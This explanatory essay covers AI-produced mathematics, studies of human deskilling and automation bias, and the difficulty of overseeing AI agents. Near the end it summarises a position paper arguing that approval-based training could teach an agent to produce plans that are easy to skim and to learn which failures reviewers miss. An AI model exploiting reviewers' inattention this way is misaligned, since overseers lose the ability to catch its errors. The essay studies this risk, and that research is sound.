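Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem published in September 2026. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. At one point the English paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the closest Lean theorem uses five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different estimate by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the English proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models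 may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a careful translator would fail on an ordinary paper. Their examples are better evidence of the practical risk, though they examined only two passages of the Navier–Stokes proof in detail.

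Somebody also has to decide whether the theorem proved in Lean is the one people wanted proved. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code and their assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official statement of the Yang–Mills prize problem does not accept that kind unless the solver also proves further properties. Running Lean again cannot settle the dispute, because Woit objects to what OpenAI claimed the theorem meant.

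Infobae reported in late November that only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

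OpenAI revised another 14 papers and said its own audit had found the problems (reported in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. A day is far shorter than the eleven years Kempe's mistake went undetected, but nobody knows how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain mistakes, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

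### What mathematicians have said since

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for the result related to the Riemann hypothesis (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era, according to Infobae. Other mathematicians could not get through the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was equally harsh about some of the texts, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought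 those he looked at cited other authors better.

These are reactions to particular papers, and the papers vary a good deal. OpenAI could also fix the bad writing, and it has promised clearer exposition and better citations in future releases. These improvements would not answer the objection from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, who declared on 11 September, before the release, that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as benchmarks.

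Someone who only needs the answer can ignore that objection. For example, an engineer who needs an error bound can use a checked theorem without reading its proof. But mathematicians work on hard problems partly because the work tends to produce methods that solve other problems, and they can't learn those methods from a proof they haven't read. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports a related worry that mathematicians may be unable to build on results if they don't know how the model reached them.

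People may in time come to understand AI's mathematical results. Mathematicians have often spent years simplifying a difficult human proof before it reached the textbooks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which OpenAI consulted, called publication the start of a process and said that people need time to fit the work into existing mathematics. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding major results that AI produces. AI might also help explain them. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write documents explaining the proof. Those documents help little if people can't follow them, and even an explanation that is easy to follow may misdescribe the code.

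### Can people learn from the machine?

Board games offer the best evidence so far that people can learn from a machine that outplays them. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked in its play for ideas that people might not have. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic concepts, then kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples.

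Four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts and then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on a new set of puzzles afterwards. They received no explanation in words, so they had to work out the idea behind the moves. Applying an idea to a new case is one sign of understanding it. However, four players is a small sample, and without a control group it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from practising that type of puzzle.

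Go provides evidence on a larger scale. AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied how human play changed afterwards in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (PNAS, 2023). They used a strong AI program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play rose markedly after 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better than new moves from earlier years.

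Professionals could have achieved some of this by memorising the openings the machine plays most often. The study rates moves by the machine's evaluations, so it cannot show whether a player could defend a move in conversation. Still, a player who explores new positions successfully has to understand something about them, and copying alone does not easily explain the increase in novelty.

Other fields may not follow. Go and chess have fixed rules and undisputed results, and a player can try out an idea hundreds of times in an evening. Professionals also have a strong reason to learn, because they cannot consult a program during a tournament game. Most users of AI face no such ban. A mathematician who needs a lemma can cite the machine's version and move on, and the more reliable the machine is, the less reason she has to study how it got there.

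### Feeling that one understands

People might also stop learning because they think they already understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Nature, 2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue this and fear that scientists will produce more while understanding less. Researchers with a good predictive model may believe they can explain what it predicts. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They may also think the tool is neutral, although it reflects the viewpoints of its makers and those in its data. Colleagues are less likely to point out these mistakes if many laboratories use the same tools.

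Their paper argues from earlier research and reports no experiment with AI. That research provides fairly strong evidence for the first illusion. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out an explanation.

Other people's knowledge can produce a similar overconfidence. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told volunteers about invented natural phenomena. Volunteers said they understood a phenomenon better when they read that scientists had explained it, although they had not seen the explanation. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. Having access to an explanation seems to be enough to make people feel that they understand it. That would make chatbots, which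 offer explanations of almost anything at any hour, a likely source of the same mistake. Sloman and Rabb described only human experts, though, so they did not test this.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Qianyue Hao and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compared scientists who used AI with those who did not, across some 41 million papers. The scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This fits the prediction that science would produce more and explore less. The comparison is observational, so productive scientists may simply have adopted AI sooner. Much of the period studied also predates chatbots. Nor does the study establish that scientists are under an illusion, because they might know that they are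 crowding into topics with plenty of data. Testing for an illusion would require asking scientists how much of their field they think they are covering and comparing their answers with what they publish.

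## Do people lose skills when a machine does the work?

When a machine does the work, people can lose a skill because they stop practising it, which researchers call deskilling, or never learn it at all. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* reports that doctors increasingly call this second problem "never-skilling", citing comments to The New York Times by Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The best-known evidence that AI deskills experts is a single observational study of doctors, while several randomised trials have tested whether people learn less when AI helps them.

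### Doctors who had used an AI system

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done in the three months after.

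The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the system and were less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. If that is what happened, the doctors may have lost a habit of searching but kept the ability to recognise an adenoma. The habit might come back within weeks, but the study was too short to show whether it did.

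The fall may also have had little to do with AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed in other ways. Detection fell at all four centres, but it fell most at the one with the highest starting rate, as one would expect if that rate had been high by chance.

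The examinations with AI switched on are also hard to interpret. In the later period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, above the 22.4% they found without it but below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. AI may have made up for only about half of the skill the doctors had lost, or the patients of early 2022 may have had fewer adenomas to find.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable reading, which they call "skill reallocation". On this reading, when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for polyps might inspect hidden folds of the bowel more thoroughly. This is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In reply to this and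 other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and said clinical studies must establish whether the effect is real.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Human Factors, 2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

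Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. People who supervise a machine may therefore retain a skill if they keep working out what the machine should be doing. But the sample was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map.

The pilots had kept their skill at moving the controls, the routine part of the work, better than their ability to understand where they were. This counts against the hope that people will hand over routine work and keep doing the thinking themselves. The pattern may not hold everywhere. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study as evidence that heavy automation has also weakened pilots' manual skills.

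### Skills and core capacities

People often fear that AI is making them stupid as well as weakening particular skills. A review by psychologists, reported by the Czech news channel ČT24, distinguishes between skills and core cognitive capacities, which this fear treats as the same. People learn skills by combining knowledge with practice, and those skills fade without regular use. Core cognitive capacities, such as working memory and attention, are general brain functions that people use in every skill.

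Core capacities may be more resistant because people also use them in many other tasks. A programmer who stops writing code by hand loses practice at that skill, but she still needs working memory to follow a conversation or cook a meal. So far, this view rests more on reasoning than on evidence. The reviewers consider it possible that decades of handing tasks to AI could affect basic brain functions, and they are concerned about children at critical stages of development, but they say it is too early to know.

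None of the main studies of AI and skill measured core capacities, such as attention span, before and after people used AI. The doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their attention span was unchanged. Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, described in *PAUSE* (2026), addresses the public worry somewhat more directly. He found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, and that the link was strongest in the young. But the link may exist because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

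### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkey

Trials that randomly assign who uses AI avoid this problem. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one of the largest in PNAS in 2025. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Their four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, pupils practised problems on material they had already been taught, then took a test without help.

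Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes three groups of pupils. One practised with their notes and textbook. Another also had GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers and drew on input from teachers. During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only notes and a textbook, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher.

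On the test, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only their books. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the GPT Base pupils had used the chatbot as a crutch. The harm largely disappeared with GPT Tutor, so a machine that helps people with their work doesn't have to stop them learning. But pupils with GPT Tutor scored about the same on the test as those with only books, after doing more than twice as well in practice, so judging the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overrated it.

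The trial took place at one school, and the tests came soon after the practice. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and used teachers' input, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its advantage.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work may behave differently from pupils, because they have a job to finish. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the code, which they had used only minutes earlier, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial.

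The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The effect is fairly large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably helped them learn.

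The AI group was not significantly faster on average, so a gain in speed did not clearly make up for this loss. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks within 35 minutes, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes, were the slowest and scored lowest, at 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%.

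These patterns fit the distinction between augmentation and substitution quite well, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. The two who scored 86% may just have been more curious programmers. The trial's evidence that access to an assistant reduced learning overall is stronger than its evidence that any particular way of using it protects learning.

### Giving up when the help stops

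Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI also affects how long people keep trying. In their first experiment, American adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant in a sidebar that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

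People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group.

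Liu and colleagues pointed this out and ran a second experiment, which screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. Among the 585 who remained, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The difference was still statistically significant, but it had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. A third experiment used reading comprehension, with 168 people in the analysis. The AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

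There is good evidence that people do somewhat worse immediately after AI help ends, and weaker evidence that they give up more. In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had not used AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people had again chosen for themselves how to use the assistant.

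Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. Instant answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never struggle alone may also not learn what they can do. If either is right, people could give up on many tasks besides fractions, which would be more serious than losing one skill. The experiments didn't test this, because nobody who had used AI for fractions then had to persist at something else. Participants also earned the same whether they tried or not, so some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

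### The essay study and its critics

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the study that attracted the most attention, used electroencephalography (EEG) to record brain activity while people wrote essays. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues divided 54 participants into three groups of 18, who wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools over three sessions. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Kosmyna and colleagues claim that "cognitive debt" built up over four months.

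In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. This assumes a stricter standard than many researchers use, but some of the results about particular essay topics rest on only two to four essays per group. They also object that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. Running more tests produces more differences by chance. The preprint also contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

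Even a sound EEG result would be hard to interpret. The study calls a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have less brain activity overall. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. And people who used a search engine were as good at quoting their own essays as people who used no tools, which counts against the idea that any outside help builds up a "debt".

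The findings about memory and ownership are the best supported. People who wrote an essay with ChatGPT's help remembered less of its wording and felt it was less their own, perhaps simply because they had written less of it. That is a real loss if the essay was meant to help them learn the material. It is not evidence of lasting damage to the brain, and the claim that "cognitive debt" accumulates rests mainly on the 18 people in the fourth session.

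### Why never-skilling may matter more

A society can usually reverse deskilling while the people who lost the skill are still working. Someone who once had a skill generally relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, and remembers enough to know what they have lost. For example, a pilot who has become poor at navigating without a map can retrain in a simulator.

Never-skilling is also harder to detect. The Polish centres could compare their doctors' performance with that of the same doctors a few months earlier. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier score to compare with, and her results may look excellent while the system is switched on. The doctors in the Polish study had all finished their training, and Budzyń and his co-authors acknowledge that evidence on less experienced doctors is scarce.

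A profession can also lose a skill through retirement, even if no individual member loses it. Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years, equal numbers join each year, and from now on no newcomer learns to work without AI. After ten years, three-quarters of the profession could still work without it, which would probably be enough in an emergency. After 30 years only a quarter could, and they would all be within ten years of retirement.

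Shen and Tamkin note that less experienced workers tend to gain most from AI in call centres, consulting, legal work and writing. A manager who wants quick results therefore has good reason to give it to juniors, who are still learning the job.

The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that people can learn less in a single sitting, but trainees have years to catch up, and their use of AI may be closer to how the Turkish pupils used GPT Tutor. Trainees might also learn other skills that turn out to be more useful.

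### Studies over longer periods

Settling this question would require following learners for years, and few researchers have done so. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui that found lasting drops in undergraduates' performance after they did coursework with AI. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested retention.

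The ten-year study is the most worrying of the long-term results because it concerns students' ordinary behaviour rather than a task invented for an experiment. But it is observational, and other things changed for students in the same period. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it was available for less than half of those ten years.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that the effect of AI on students' results did not vary significantly with the length of the course or experiment. This does not support the idea that harm steadily accumulates, but only studies lasting much longer than a term could rule it out.

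Long trials are also hard to run because people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of that group did. In the next pilot, about a quarter did despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by recording participants' screens for about an hour, but recording them throughout a three-year apprenticeship would hardly be practical.

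### When a lost skill is no loss

All these studies test people without the machine. A defender of AI can fairly ask why that matters, since losing a skill does no harm if the tool is always available and does the job better than the person ever did. The Atlantic, quoted in The Week, called AI in colonoscopy "plainly beneficial" even if individual doctors became slightly less sharp.

The tool doesn't have to be on all the time to benefit patients as a group. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 percentage points. If doctors who get used to the system do find 6 points fewer when it is off, as in Poland, the gain would still outweigh the loss if the system were on for more than about 43% of examinations (6 ÷ (6 + 8)), though patients examined without it would be worse off.

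However, this calculation assumes the 8-point gain is accurate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in the comparison groups of such trials had already lost some skill by using AI, which would make the system look better than it is. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining how each trial was run. She also reports that her hospital at Stanford tried a similar system for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without, and stopped using it. In Poland, the doctors did no better with AI than they had before it arrived. If those figures are typical, doctors using AI do no better than doctors who have kept the skill and work without it, however often AI is available.

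The defence works best for skills people would not otherwise have had. Shen and Tamkin mention a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI, but not after it was withdrawn. The study compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had lost no skills, and their employer had gained some data science work. A doctor who moves to a hospital without the system is in a worse position, because her new patients will assume she can manage without it.

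Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that this defence doesn't justify dropping fractions from school, even though a calculator is better at them than any pupil and is nearly always to hand, because pupils who haven't mastered fractions can't go on to algebra. Teachers know from long experience what depends on fractions, but it is much less clear what a young programmer who lets the machine do her debugging today will need from that practice in ten years.

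## Can people still catch the machine's errors?

Many organisations let a machine do the work and keep a person to watch it, approve its decisions and take over in an emergency. This relies on people still being able to supervise the machine after they have lost some skill at the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to make people worse at these duties.

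### What automation leaves people to do

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a plant partly because they think human operators are unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the harder tasks, which are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Experienced operators move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing above and below the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may also overcorrect, and will then struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from her own corrections. She usually has to take over after something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than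 before even though she gets less practice.

She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time for that.

Watching the system is hard too. According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to something that rarely changes. Detecting rare faults therefore requires an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

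Even an attentive operator can't repeat the computer's reasoning in real time, because the designers installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to assess them either. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule, because people can often recognise a bad result even when they couldn't have produced a better one.

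Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and experience in industry, not a new experiment. She didn't want designers to give up on automation. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on operator training.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which neither had been trained to do.

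The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed, and in less than a minute it was entering a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The original fault, ice that made the displayed speeds wrong, lasted about a minute at most. The crew never applied the standard procedure for flying without reliable speed readings. Bainbridge's argument fits this case well because the autopilot normally did all the flying at that altitude. The pilots had no chance to practise, so they had never acquired the skill they needed when they had to take over without warning in turbulence.

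The crew also had to work out which of the machine's signals to believe. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that the nose should go up. BEA thinks the pilot may have followed it. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, because its computers normally prevent stalls, but that protection had switched off.

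The stall warning was correct, but its design made it confusing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data the warning relied on, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but doing so could restart the warning, and raising the nose could silence it. At least twice, the pilot appears to have reacted to the returning warning by raising the nose. General distrust of automation would not have saved the crew, who needed to distrust the flight director but believe the stall warning.

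BEA attributes the accident to poor manual flying, poor coordination between the pilots, and a cockpit display that never clearly showed them that the speed readings disagreed. Crews in earlier incidents had failed to apply the same procedure, and the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had not corrected this. One accident can't show that automation has made flying more dangerous, and airliners became much safer over the decades in which they became more automated.

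### Accepting a wrong suggestion

The Airbus pilots at least got a warning that the autopilot had disconnected. An AI system usually presents wrong answers the same way as right ones, so people have to notice the errors unprompted. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes them less likely to do so.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast). They used the standard BI-RADS categories to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked, and they also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

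| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. The inexperienced group's accuracy fell below 20%, a figure that RBC-Ukraine, citing the Daily Mail, wrongly attributed to experienced specialists. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not see which of its doctors could catch an error.

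Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, as well as wrong ones misleading them. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which would tend to lead to unnecessary tests. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate, but such frequent errors should also have made the system's unreliability easier to notice.

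Language models can have a similar effect on people solving puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave right or wrong answers.

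In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People who used it were also more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each question did not remove the effect.

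Surrender could still make people more accurate on average. If the 25-point gain and 15-point loss held for any mix of right and wrong answers, people would do better with the chatbot as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ (25 + 15)). This is a strong argument for using a good system, but a society that relies on people to catch the system's mistakes also needs to know what happens when it is wrong.

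People who can't tell whether an answer is right can still say they don't know, which gives someone else a chance to look into it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to say so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

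In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" to 36% of questions, while people who could consult it said this to 6%. In the second, a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The third experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. When no money was at stake, people with AI got 10% of the answers right and people without it got 28%, yet average confidence was about 76 with AI and 30 without.

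Marcoccia and colleagues then paid participants in some groups 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With AI available and a reminder of the stakes before each question, people said "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2% without stakes but well below the 41% among people who had the same stakes and no AI. They also asked for advice less often. This gives some support to the lead author of the mammography study, who told the journal's publisher, the radiology society RSNA, that making users feel accountable can reduce automation bias.

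In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake, people who saw it said "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice. Search engines and office software also increasingly show AI answers without being asked.

These experiments don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life, since Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions it would get wrong. Trusting a chatbot about a well-known film is also fairly reasonable. But the participants could have stayed unsure after reading the answer, and few did.

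### Does overseeing an AI agent make people worse at it?

In the experiments, people judged one answer at a time. An AI agent may take dozens of steps, and its user may have to approve some of them while the agent is still working. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this kind of supervision weakens the abilities people need to do it.

A good overseer needs to know the subject, stay alert and keep track of what the agent is doing and why. But the agent does the work that would have kept her knowledge current, and it produces plans and reasoning faster than she can read them. It may also ask for permission so often that she stops paying attention to what she approves. So as she relies on the agent more, she becomes less able to supervise it.

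This is largely Bainbridge's argument applied to AI agents, but Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training may teach the model to produce more of them, even if nobody intends it, which makes careful review less likely. A model might also learn which failures people tend to miss.

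In their position paper, they describe the training loop as a possibility they haven't measured. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from programmers' accounts of their own work. They also cite the EEG study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, which is weak evidence of lasting harm.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the view that the effects of AI agents are modest and that people will adapt to them as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. This shows that supervising agents is harder to learn than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn it. Bainbridge gives a better reason for doubt, which is that people develop working knowledge of a process only through use and feedback. A reviewer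 who approves a hidden error may never find out, and so may not learn from it.

Others think better tools will solve the problem, for example by explaining more clearly what an agent has done. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that people need to be alert to use an explanation, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display cures the tiredness of someone who has been approving actions all day. Air France 447 gives some support to both sides. A clear message that the airspeeds disagreed might have helped the crew a great deal, but they failed to respond to a loud and correct warning.

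The most optimistic view is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that developers can't rely on training on human preferences to achieve it, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers to ones that make them think. This is a good objection to measuring success by ordinary users' approval. It is weaker against a developer who employs rested experts and checks their ratings independently, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that preference training can help if developers audit it this way.

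### When is checking cheaper than doing?

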